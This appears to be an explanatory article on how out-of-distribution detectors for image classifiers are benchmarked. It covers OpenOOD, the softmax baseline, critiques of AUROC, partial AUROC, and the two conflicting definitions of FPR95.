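# How out-of-distribution detectors are scored, and how realistic their benchmarks are

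## How an out-of-distribution detector is tested

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier trained to sort photographs into ten classes will put every photograph into one of the ten, even if it shows something that belongs to none of them. An out-of-distribution detector is added to the classifier to flag such photographs. It gives each input a novelty score, and a high score means that the input looks unlike the training data. Researchers call an input from the same source as the training data in-distribution (ID), and an input from any other source out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier.

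In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) pointed out that classifiers tend to fail on data that differ from their training data, and that they often fail with high confidence, so users get no warning. Their example was a medical diagnosis model that should flag difficult cases for a human but doesn't.

Suppose a version of that model reads chest X-rays, writes the reports and files them in patients' records itself. It was trained on scans of adults, and one day it receives a scan of a small child. Its ordinary output may not show that anything is unusual. If a detector gives the scan a high novelty score, the agent stops before filing and a radiologist reads the scan instead, which is called deferral. Deferral helps only if the detector flags the right scans, and radiologists have limited time for false alarms,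 so a test has to measure both how many unusual scans the detector catches and how many ordinary ones it flags by mistake.

### The score, the threshold and the four outcomes

A detector needs a scoring function $S$, which gives each input $x$ a novelty score $S(x)$, and a threshold $\lambda$. The system flags every input that scores above $\lambda$ and handles the rest as usual. Each input is either ID or OOD, and the system either flags it or doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

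| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **OOD input** | Correct alarm | Miss |
| **ID input** | False alarm | Correct acceptance |

Suppose the hospital tries its detector on 200 scans of adults and 50 of children, and the detector flags 10 of the adult scans and 40 of the child scans. The false-alarm rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, here 10 of 200, or 5 percent. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags, here 40 of 50, or 80 percent, and the miss rate is the remaining 20 percent. Lowering the threshold never reduces the false-alarm rate or the detection rate. Many papers use the terms "true positives" and "false positives" instead, but the positive class is ID in some papers and OOD in others.

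Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found no formal definition of OOD in earlier work, so they proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*. Roughly, one distribution is OOD with respect to another if nearly all of its probability lies in a region of possible inputs and labels where the other has almost none. For image classifiers, this means an image is OOD if its correct label is missing from the classifier's list, so a photo of a car is OOD for a classifier whose labels are all animals.

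The rule about labels makes tests easy to build. Anyone with a classifier can take a second dataset, check that its classes don't overlap with those in the classifier's training data, and use its images as outliers.

### The softmax baseline

That is more or less what Hendrycks and Gimpel did. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with repurposing existing datasets as outliers, at a time when work on anomalies in deep classifiers often relied on low-quality or proprietary data. Their test has four steps:

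1. Train a classifier on the training part of an ID dataset.
2. Run it on the test part of the same dataset, which it has never seen, and record a novelty score for each image.
3. Run the same classifier, unchanged, on images from another dataset and record their scores too.
4. Compare the two sets of scores. The better the detector, the less they overlap.

Their novelty score needs nothing beyond the classifier's own output. For each class $k$ a classifier computes a raw number $z_k$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

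$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the maximum softmax probability, which people commonly read as the classifier's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated a low maximum as a sign of novelty. The score is $S(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k$, so higher values indicate greater novelty.

Taken at face value, the probability is a poor guide. The exponential turns modest gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. With three classes and logits of 5, 2 and 1, for example, the top class gets 94 percent. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence was 91 percent. The method can still work because confidence on familiar images tends to be even higher, and a detector only needs the two groups to differ, even if both are near the top of the scale.

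One experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The outliers came from SUN, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. The classifier's average confidence on the scenes was 72 percent, although it could not have labelled any of them correctly. Even so, a randomly chosen scene had a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image about 95 percent of the time.

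That last figure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as one of two metrics, and they had two objections to plain accuracy. First, when one class is much more common than the other, a detector can score well by always guessing the common class. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99 percent accurate. Second, accuracy requires a threshold, and the right threshold depends on how many false alarms someone will accept to avoid a miss. The AUROC requires no threshold because it depends only on how the scores rank the inputs. It is 50 percent for random scores and 100 percent for perfect separation.

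Their other metric, the AUPR, is the area under the precision-recall curve. When outliers are the positive class, recall is the detection rate and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD (40 of the 50 flagged scans in the hospital's trial). They added the AUPR because they considered the AUROC less than ideal when one class is much more common than the other. A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of positives in the test, so they printed that share next to each result.

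Two of their results, both with an AUROC of 95 percent, show why this habit was useful. In the test of CIFAR-10 against SUN, 67 percent of the inputs were outliers, and the AUPR for detecting them was 97 percent. In a test on Reuters news stories, the outliers were stories on 12 subjects that the classifier had not been trained on. They made up only 7.2 percent of the inputs, and the AUPR was 60 percent.

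The choice of outliers also mattered a good deal. The baseline's AUROC was 75 percent for a classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics, with 5 other topics as outliers. For a system trained on the *Wall Street Journal* to label parts of speech, it was 80 percent when the outliers were tweets but only 61 percent when they were blog posts, which are closer in style to newspaper prose. The baseline's AUROC is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which two datasets were used.

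*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) added a third metric, the share of outliers that pass when the threshold is set to pass 95 percent of ID images. Its detector, ODIN, cut that share from the baseline's 34.7 percent to 4.3 percent.

### OpenOOD, the common protocol

Results were hard to compare because researchers chose their own pairs of datasets. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) complained in *OpenOOD* that some papers reported only the datasets on which their method did well, and that even papers using the same benchmark prepared the images differently. Scores on some benchmarks were above 99 percent, which left little room to tell methods apart. In response, Yang and colleagues built a shared codebase with 35 methods and nine benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks were for OOD detection proper, and the other five came from neighbouring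 fields, such as detecting defects in industrial products.

OpenOOD version 1.5 followed in June 2023 with a public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). OpenOOD has become the common reference. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, credit it with standardising the evaluation and still call the maximum softmax probability the canonical baseline.

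Version 1.5 has four standard benchmarks, each named after its ID dataset: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-200. CIFAR-100 has the same kind of small images as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. ImageNet-1K has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and ImageNet-200 is a subset with 200 of those classes for people with less computing power. Each benchmark pairs its ID dataset with several outlier datasets, divided into a near group and a far group. Near outliers look much like the ID images but show other kinds of object, while far outliers, such as digits or textures, also differ in general appearance.

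That distinction works for CIFAR, but ImageNet's 1,000 classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not group the datasets by content. Instead, they put the datasets on which existing detectors did worse in the near group.

The table shows the make-up of two of the benchmarks. Some of the counts come from *Neuron Activation Coverage* (2023), which follows the OpenOOD protocol. The count for OpenImage-O comes from pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.openood*.

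| | CIFAR-10 benchmark | ImageNet-1K benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ID test images | 9,000 | 45,000 |
| Near outliers | CIFAR-100 (test set of 10,000); Tiny ImageNet, small images of objects (about 7,800) | SSB-hard, 980 other classes from the larger ImageNet-21K (49,000); NINCO, a hand-picked set (5,879) |
| Far outliers | MNIST, handwritten digits (10,000); SVHN, house numbers (26,032); Textures (5,640); Places365, scenes (35,195) | iNaturalist, plants and animals (10,000); Textures (5,640); OpenImage-O, varied photographs (15,869) |
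| ID validation images | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Validation outliers | 1,000 from Tiny ImageNet | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |

The CIFAR-100 benchmark is nearly the same, with CIFAR-10 taking its turn as a near outlier set. ImageNet-200 shares its outliers with ImageNet-1K.

Some of the unusual image counts come from cleaning. Tiny ImageNet and Places365 contain pictures that belong to a CIFAR class, and a detector that correctly accepted one would be scored as wrong. The curators therefore removed about 1,200 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365.

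Many detectors have adjustable parameters, which OpenOOD can set using the validation images. It tries several values and keeps the one with the best AUROC on those images. In earlier papers, researchers often chose these values using the test outliers, which inflates the reported performance. In version 1.5, the validation outliers belong to different classes from the test outliers. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that researchers who reproduce families of detectors now choose settings on this split.

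Once the settings are fixed, the detector scores the ID test images and each outlier set, and OpenOOD computes the metrics separately for each pairing of the ID test set with an outlier set. The main results are the average AUROC over the near sets and the average over the far sets. Each dataset has equal weight in its average, so in the ImageNet-1K benchmark the 5,879 images of NINCO count as much as the 49,000 of SSB-hard. For the CIFAR benchmarks and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues also averaged over three separately trained classifiers, whereas version 1 used a single run of each method.

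The softmax baseline holds up respectably under this protocol, as its AUROC figures in percent show.

| ID dataset | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.0 | 85.2 |

In the CIFAR-100 row, far outliers are harder to detect than near ones, so the names don't reliably indicate difficulty. The ranking of methods also varies between datasets, and Zhang and colleagues found no method that was best on all of them. ASH, a detector that modifies the classifier's internal activations before scoring, reached 95.7 percent on the far outliers of ImageNet-1K, more than ten points above the baseline. On the far outliers of CIFAR-10, it reached 78.5 percent, about twelve points below the baseline there.

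Version 1.5 also has two "full-spectrum" benchmarks, built on ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K. They keep the same outliers but add more images of the familiar classes to the ID side, including corrupted images, images in other styles such as drawings, and newly collected photographs. A blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog, so under the rule about labels, flagging it is a false alarm. All the current methods that Zhang and colleagues tested did markedly worse when these images were included.

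The share of outliers in a test varies widely between dataset pairs. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, outliers make up 80 percent of the test images when they come from Places365 and 39 percent when they come from Textures. With ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset, the share is 52 percent for SSB-hard and 12 percent for NINCO. Rozumnyi and colleagues built a new outlier set from mislabelled images in ImageNet's own validation set. It has 655 images, which are tested alongside 48,365 ID images and make up 1.3 percent of the total. All of these shares result from how many images somebody managed to collect and clean, and none is an estimate of how often a classifier in use would encounter something new.

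## AUROC and what a ranking measure leaves out

Researchers report AUROC for nearly all benchmarks, even though the share of outliers varies widely between them. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks examples, which makes it convenient but also causes most of its weaknesses.

### From a list of scores to an area

Suppose a detector gives four ID inputs the scores 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four OOD inputs the scores 4, 5, 7 and 8. The threshold starts above 8, so the detector flags nothing, and we then lower it past one score at a time.

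| Score just passed | Kind of input | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | OOD | 0% | 25% |
| 7 | OOD | 0% | 50% |
| 6 | ID | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | OOD | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | OOD | 25% | 100% |
| 3 | ID | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | ID | 75% | 100% |
| 1 | ID | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, rises whenever the threshold passes an OOD score and moves right whenever it passes an ID score. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up and then straight across, while the curve of a detector that does no better than chance follows the diagonal.

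The area under this curve consists of four columns, one for each ID input, each 0.25 wide. A column's height is the share of OOD inputs that score above its ID input. That share is 0.5 for the ID input with a score of 6 and 1 for the other three, so the AUROC is 0.25 × (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.875.

Counting pairs gives the same number. Four ID inputs and four OOD inputs make 16 pairs, and in 14 of them the OOD input has the higher score. The two exceptions are 4 against 6 and 5 against 6. In general, with ties counting as half,

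$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(X_{\text{out}}) > S(X_{\text{in}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(S(X_{\text{out}}) = S(X_{\text{in}})\big)$$

where $X_{\text{out}}$ is a random OOD input and $X_{\text{in}}$ a random ID input. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) describes the AUROC of an OOD detector in the same way.

The interpretation is much older than OOD detection. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curve*, explained it to radiologists with a set of 109 CT images. One reader rated each image on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 58 normal and 51 abnormal images make 2,958 pairs, each worth up to one point, and the reader scored 2,642, for an AUROC of 0.893. The standard error was 0.032, so a test with about a hundred images leaves the AUROC uncertain by several percentage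 points.

Like the threshold, the base rate (the share of inputs met in use that are OOD) does not affect the AUROC. If the test above contained ten copies of every OOD input, 140 of 160 pairs would be in the right order and the AUROC would still be 0.875, though precision would change. The scale of the scores does not matter either. Cubing all eight scores turns 6 into 216 and 7 into 343 but leaves their order unchanged, as would any other increasing transformation.

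AUROC suits researchers who want to compare methods without choosing an application. One detector's scores may be probabilities and another's distances, and the researchers may not yet know whether a detector will be used in a hospital or a factory. *Low-Power, Neuromorphic, Acoustic Anomaly Detection for Persistent Machine Monitoring* (2026) makes this case for detectors that listen for faults in machines, because the right threshold depends on how serious a false alarm is and no labelled faults are available for training.

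AUROC ignores the scale of the scores, so a detector can have a perfect AUROC even if only a tiny gap separates its ID scores from its OOD scores. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) therefore proposed an alternative, the AUTC, that penalises poor separation.

### Two detectors with the same AUROC

More seriously, two detectors can have the same AUROC and behave very differently at any threshold that someone would actually use. In a made-up example, detectors A and B both give ID inputs scores that follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores of OOD inputs are also normal, with mean 2 and standard deviation 2 for A, and mean 1.265 and standard deviation 1 for B.

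The AUROC is easy to compute in this case. Subtract the score of a random ID input from that of a random OOD input. The difference is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $1 + \sigma^2$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the OOD scores. The AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than $z$. The fraction is $2/\sqrt{5}$ for A and $1.265/\sqrt{2}$ for B. Both are about 0.894, so both detectors have an AUROC of 0.814.

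Now suppose the hospital accepts one false alarm per thousand ordinary scans. The threshold has to be 3.09, the value that 0.1 percent of ID scores exceed. That is only about half a standard deviation above the average outlier score for detector A, so A catches 29 percent of outliers. It is 1.8 standard deviations above the average for B, so B catches 3 percent.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate of A | Detection rate of B |
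|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 29% | 3% |
| 1% | 44% | 14% |
| 10% | 64% | 49% |
| 30% | 77% | 77% |
| 50% | 84% | 90% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

The two ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 30 percent. Detector A gives some outliers scores far above those of nearly all ID inputs, so it does better with a strict threshold. But its outlier scores are so spread out that 16 percent of them fall below the average ID score, compared with 10 percent for B, so B does better with a lax threshold. The two advantages cancel in the total area, giving the detectors the same AUROC, even though B is better only at false-alarm rates that hardly anyone would accept.

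Many users care about low false-alarm rates. Experts on anti-virus software put the tolerable rate at around one in 10,000 or lower, according to *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2023). At that rate, detector A would catch a fifth of the outliers and detector B almost none.

Crossing curves are probably common too. Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, points out that researchers tend to compare similar classifiers, often successive small improvements of one design, and the curves of similar classifiers are likely to cross. He cites a comparison of several classifiers on ten datasets, where only one dataset had a classifier that was best at every point.

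### Does the AUROC use a different ruler for each detector?

Hand's main objection would apply even if ROC curves never crossed. It starts from the premise that how bad a miss is, relative to a false alarm, depends on the problem and not on the detector. For example, how bad it is to file a wrong report about a child, compared with wasting a few minutes of a radiologist's time, is the same whichever detector the hospital bought.

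Let $c$ be the cost of a miss as a share of the two costs added together, and let $\pi_{\text{out}}$ and $\pi_{\text{in}}$ be the shares of OOD and ID inputs. At threshold $t$, with miss rate $m(t)$ and false-alarm rate $a(t)$, the expected loss is

$$L(t;c) = c\,\pi_{\text{out}}\,m(t) + (1-c)\,\pi_{\text{in}}\,a(t)$$

For each value of $c$, a detector has a threshold that minimizes this loss. If ID and OOD inputs are equally common and a false alarm counts twice as much as a miss, the best threshold is 1.67 for detector A and 1.18 for detector B. A would then flag about 5 percent of ID inputs and B about 12 percent.

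People often don't know $c$ in advance. They could instead weight each possible value by how plausible it seems and average the smallest achievable loss over all of them. Hand proved that the AUROC is equivalent to an average of this kind, which equals $2\pi_{\text{in}}\pi_{\text{out}}(1-\text{AUROC})$ if the weight on each threshold is the proportion of all inputs that score there. But those proportions and the link between thresholds and costs both depend on the detector's own scores, so the weights on the cost ratios vary from one detector to another. Hand compares this to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller by looking at the numbers.

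In one of his examples, two classifiers each have an AUROC of 0.75. For one, the AUROC puts about 70 percent of the weight on the case where both errors are equally serious, and for the other it puts no weight on that case.

Hand's remedy, the H measure, weights cost ratios the same way for every classifier, giving the most weight to equal costs and little to extreme ratios. It can reverse AUROC's ranking of two models. When Hand fitted two models to a small dataset on bank customers, the one with the lower AUROC (0.567 against 0.591) had the higher H (0.038 against 0.035). Neither model was much better than chance, so the example is little evidence of how often such reversals happen.

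In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied that the AUROC is a sound measure of ranking. The probability that a random OOD input outscores a random ID input means the same thing for every detector. Hand's objection applies only to using the AUROC as an average of losses. Even then, they argued, the problem comes from assuming that users always choose the best threshold.

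They dropped that assumption. In their version, someone picks a test input at random and uses its score as the threshold, whatever the costs happen to be. The relative importance of misses and false alarms, taking both cost and frequency into account, is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1. The expected loss is then

$$\frac{1-\text{AUROC}}{2} + \frac{1}{4}$$

for every detector, so the ruler no longer changes. Even a perfect detector has a loss of one quarter, because a random threshold is often in the wrong place.

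The mathematics works, but it makes the odd assumption that people choose thresholds without regard to costs. Flach and colleagues are right that users often miss the best threshold, for instance because the best one on validation data is not the best on new data. But those users can still consider costs, as when a hospital with two radiologists on duty sets a stricter threshold than one with twenty.

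Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, reached Hand's conclusion again without mentioning costs. They converted each score into the probability that the input belongs to a given class. A given threshold on that probability, such as 90 percent, should be equally likely to be chosen for any classifier, but using the AUROC amounts to assuming that its likelihood depends on the classifier.

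They also found that the AUROC is coherent when the system has to flag a fixed share of inputs but nobody knows yet what that share will be. Radiologists, for example, may be able to read only so many scans a day. Using the AUROC then means treating every share as equally likely, so that sending 95 percent of scans to a radiologist counts as much as sending 5 percent. Hand and Anagnostopoulos think this assumption is seldom if ever appropriate.

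The ranking interpretation still holds. Its weakness is that a detector in use has to decide whether to flag one input at a time, rather than compare a random outlier with a random ordinary input.

### Partial AUROC

An obvious repair is to measure only the part of the curve that matters. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, was an early proponent. If $D(u)$ is the detection rate at false-alarm rate $u$, the partial AUROC up to a limit $\alpha$, rescaled so that a perfect detector gets 1, is

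$$\text{pAUROC}(\alpha) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} D(u)\,du$$

The partial AUROC is the average detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0 to $\alpha$. It counts only the pairs that include one of the highest-scoring ID inputs. In the example with eight scores and a limit of 25 percent, only the ID input that scored 6 counts, and the partial AUROC is 0.5. With a limit of 10 percent, detector A gets about 0.55 and detector B about 0.33, although the full AUROC could not separate them.

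The DCASE challenge, a competition that includes a task on detecting faulty machines by their sound, uses this 10 percent limit. *Description and Discussion on DCASE2020 Challenge Task2* (2020) explains that people stop trusting a system that often raises false alarms. The challenge still used both full and partial AUROC in 2026. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (2026) combines them in a harmonic mean, so a good full AUROC can't make up for a very poor partial one.

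The main drawback is that someone has to choose the limit, the kind of decision researchers could avoid with the AUROC. Dodd and Pepe (2003), in *Partial AUC Estimation and Regression*, wrote that in medicine the choice should depend on the harm of a false positive and the benefit of a true positive, and that it needs input from health services specialists and economists. Results with different limits also aren't comparable.

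A narrow range of false-alarm rates also leaves less data. In Dodd and Pepe's simulations with 50 people in each group and a 10 percent limit on the false-alarm rate, the estimate was off by 4.3 percent on average, and the bias became negligible as the groups grew. OOD benchmarks are much larger, but their limits can be much lower. OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 benchmark has 9,000 ID test images, so a limit of 0.1 percent leaves only the nine with the highest scores.

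Partial AUROC also averages over a range of false-positive rates. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* recounts McClish's comparison of CT readings made with and without the patient's clinical history, in which the difference was statistically significant at a false-positive rate of exactly 10 percent but not over the range from 0 to 10 percent. A user who needs a rate of 0.1 percent has the opposite problem, because 99 percent of that range lies above it. Škvára and colleagues found that measures emphasising low false-positive rates matched practitioners' needs better than the full AUROC did. One measure they considered weights each detection rate by the inverse of the false-positive rate, which gives the far left of the curve much more influence.

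### The best score depends on the outliers

So far the outliers have been held fixed. Changing them can change which detector is best, and the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, explains why.

Suppose we knew how likely each input $x$ was among ID inputs, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and among outliers, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$. We want to catch as many outliers as possible with a fixed budget of false alarms. Flagging inputs like $x$ uses up $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ of the budget and adds $p_{\text{out}}(x)$ to the detection rate. The best plan is to begin with the inputs that offer the most detection per false alarm and continue until the budget runs out. That means ranking inputs by the likelihood ratio

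$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

Scoring each input by the ratio of its density under the outlier distribution to its density under the in-distribution gives the highest possible detection rate at every false-alarm rate, and therefore the highest possible AUROC. But the ratio depends on the outlier distribution, so different outliers can change how it ranks inputs.

To make this concrete, imagine a detector that sees only the average brightness of a chest X-ray, on a scale where ordinary scans have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Overexposed scans have mean 3 and underexposed scans have mean −3, both with standard deviation 1. All three groups follow a normal distribution. Three possible novelty scores have these AUROCs:

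| Novelty score | Overexposed outliers | Underexposed outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.983 | 0.017 |
| Darkness (minus the brightness) | 0.017 | 0.983 |
| Distance from average brightness | 0.967 | 0.967 |

Brightness is the best possible score when the outliers are overexposed and a terrible one when they are underexposed. Distance from average brightness is not quite the best score against either group alone, but it is the best against an even mixture of both. If a broken scanner produced only images of almost exactly average brightness, the detector should flag the most typical-looking scans.

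Flagging the inputs that are rarest among ID data is the best rule if outliers are spread evenly over all possible inputs, because $p_{\text{out}}$ is then constant and the ratio depends only on $p_{\text{in}}$. An even spread is still an assumption when nothing is known about the outliers.

Škvára and colleagues found that performance measures were uninformative when the anomalies used to compare detectors came from a different distribution than those in the final test. They concluded that anomaly detectors can be compared only with representative examples of the anomalies, and called the result "disturbing".

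The one exception they found was a measure that uses no anomalies, the volume of the region of inputs that a detector accepts as normal at a given false-alarm rate. A detector that encloses the normal data more tightly accepts a smaller volume. But the number of samples needed to estimate this volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and even a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

### Objects that never receive a score

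An input that never gets a score can't affect the AUROC. This hardly matters when the detector scores every image, but it matters a lot in object detection, where a model has to find each object in an image, draw a box around it and name it.

Such a model typically proposes about a thousand boxes per image and discards those below a confidence threshold. The OOD detector scores only the boxes that remain. If a car's camera films a camel and the model draws no box around it, the camel gets no novelty score, so it is missing from the pairs that the AUROC counts.

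*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) examined the standard benchmark for this task. The benchmark uses models trained on Pascal VOC, which has 20 object categories, or on the driving dataset BDD100k, and takes its outlier images from COCO and Open Images. It treats every box a model predicts in the outlier images as OOD and every box in the ID test images as ID. One common model trained on BDD100k predicted no boxes in 59 percent of the Open Images outliers and 45 percent of the COCO outliers. The published AUROC and FPR95 (the false-positive rate at a 95 percent true-positive rate) therefore came from only about 40 percent of the Open Images outliers. The boxes that are scored may not contain the novel object either. In one of the paper's illustrations, the model missed the camels and mistakenly detected a car, and only the car's box counts towards the score.

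Montoya and colleagues built a benchmark that also measures the share of labelled novel objects that a system finds and marks as unknown. This share averaged about 14 percent for objects similar to the training categories. For the least similar objects, it was about 3 percent with methods that use the model's outputs, alone or with its internal features, and about 9 percent with methods that use only internal features. AUROC and FPR95 gave little indication that systems missed most novel objects, and showed no clear difference between similar and dissimilar objects.

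The new measure depends on complete labels, because a system gets no credit for correctly marking an unlabelled object as unknown. Montoya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the measure alongside AUROC and FPR95. The results also depend on the confidence threshold for keeping boxes. Lowering the threshold would give the OOD detector more novel objects to score, but also more low-confidence boxes.

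## The false-positive rate at 95 percent true-positive rate and the choice of a threshold

The AUROC covers every threshold, but a deployed detector uses only one. Many papers on OOD detection therefore also report FPR95, the false-positive rate at a 95 percent true-positive rate. Lower values are better, and a detector with random scores gets 95 percent. Papers differ in which class they treat as positive, so FPR95 can refer to two different metrics.

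### What FPR95 measures

If in-distribution (ID) inputs are the positive class, a true positive is an ID input that the detector accepts. At a true-positive rate of 95 percent, the detector flags the other 5 percent of ID inputs, so the false-alarm rate is fixed at 5 percent. A false positive is an outlier that the detector accepts, so FPR95 is the miss rate, the share of outliers that the detector fails to flag at that threshold.

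If OOD inputs are the positive class, a true positive is an outlier that the detector flags. FPR95 is then the false-alarm rate, or the share of ordinary inputs that the detector flags, when its threshold is set to catch 95 percent of outliers.

Detectors A and B from the previous section, which have the same AUROC, show how much this matters. As before, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the outlier scores. When ID is positive, the threshold is 1.645, the value that 5 percent of ID scores exceed. When OOD is positive, the threshold is $\mu - 1.645\sigma$, the value that 95 percent of outlier scores exceed. The two metrics are then

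$$\text{FPR95}_{\text{ID positive}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1.645-\mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{FPR95}_{\text{OOD positive}} = \Phi(1.645\,\sigma-\mu)$$

| | ID positive | OOD positive |
|---|---|---|
| What is fixed | False-alarm rate, at 5% | Detection rate, at 95% |
| What FPR95 measures | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
| Where the threshold comes from | ID scores | Outlier scores |
| FPR95 of detector A | 43% | 90% |
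| FPR95 of detector B | 65% | 65% |

Switching definitions reverses the ranking of A and B, with a clear gap each time. A's lowest-scoring outliers score below most ID inputs, so catching them means flagging nearly every input. B gets the same result under both definitions because its ID and outlier scores have the same spread.

A hospital should buy detector A if it can tolerate false alarms on at most 5 percent of ordinary scans, and detector B if it must catch 95 percent of outliers, though with B its radiologists would also have to read 65 percent of the ordinary scans.

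Readers cannot tell from a paper's AUROC which class it treated as positive when computing FPR95. Swapping the two classes and reversing the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged but measures FPR95 at a different point on the curve.

The definitions also differ in whether a user can set the threshold before seeing any outliers. A hospital can find the threshold that flags 5 percent of its ordinary scans from those scans alone. To find the threshold that catches 95 percent of outliers, it would need a sample of the outliers it is going to meet. Benchmark researchers have that sample because it is the test set. The resulting rate measures how many false alarms it would take to catch nearly all of those particular outliers, but nobody could have set the threshold without them.

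### Both definitions are still in use

The ODIN paper, which added the metric in 2017, reported the miss rate, the share of outliers accepted as ID. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still defines it that way, with ID samples as positive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) uses the same definition and reports an average FPR95 of 66.5 percent over 14 image models and three outlier datasets, with ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset. On average, then, about two-thirds of the outliers were accepted as ID. A reader who assumed that outliers were the positive class would wrongly conclude that the detectors flagged two-thirds of the ID images.

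The other definition is just as easy to find. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes FPR95 as the share of normal samples that a model wrongly flags when it detects 95 percent of outliers. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which deals with data in the form of networks, also counts ID samples mistaken for OOD. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, sets the threshold from the scores of its anomalous test data and reports the share of clean data above it.

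Yang and colleagues treated ID samples as positive in version 1 of OpenOOD, but in version 1.5 Zhang and colleagues treated OOD samples as positive, which they described as the convention in machine learning and in Hendrycks and Gimpel's original work. By these descriptions, FPR95 was a miss rate in version 1 and a false-alarm rate in version 1.5, so the two versions' FPR95 figures aren't comparable, although their AUROCs are.

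Some papers mix the definitions. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical images, adopts OpenOOD's metrics with OOD as the positive class, then defines FPR95 as the false-positive rate when 95 percent of ID data is correctly classified. Read literally, that rate would always be 5 percent, because the false positives would be the other 5 percent of ID data. FPR95 here presumably means the miss rate. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of outliers mistaken for ID, but says it gives insight into a model's tendency to raise false alarms.

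These terms can be confusing even when a paper uses them consistently. *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guarrera, Jin and colleagues, 2021) treats ID inputs as positive, so one of its headings equates false alarms with false negatives. That is correct under its definition, but most people would expect a false alarm to be a false positive.

Software libraries also disagree on which class is positive. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* labels outliers as positive and computes a false-alarm rate, although its documentation refers readers to the ODIN paper for the metric. The detectors library labels ID inputs as positive and computes a miss rate. Detector B would therefore score better than detector A in pytorch-ood but worse in the detectors library.

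Changing the 95 to another number has opposite effects on the false-alarm rate under the two definitions. *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, argues for FPR99 with ID as the positive class. In its almond task, every wrongly rejected almond is wasted, so the false-alarm rate should be 1 percent rather than 5, but contaminants that get through are dangerous. Under this definition, FPR99 is 56 percent for detector A and 86 percent for B. With OOD as the positive class, FPR99 would require the detector to catch 99 percent of outliers, causing more false alarms than at 95 percent.

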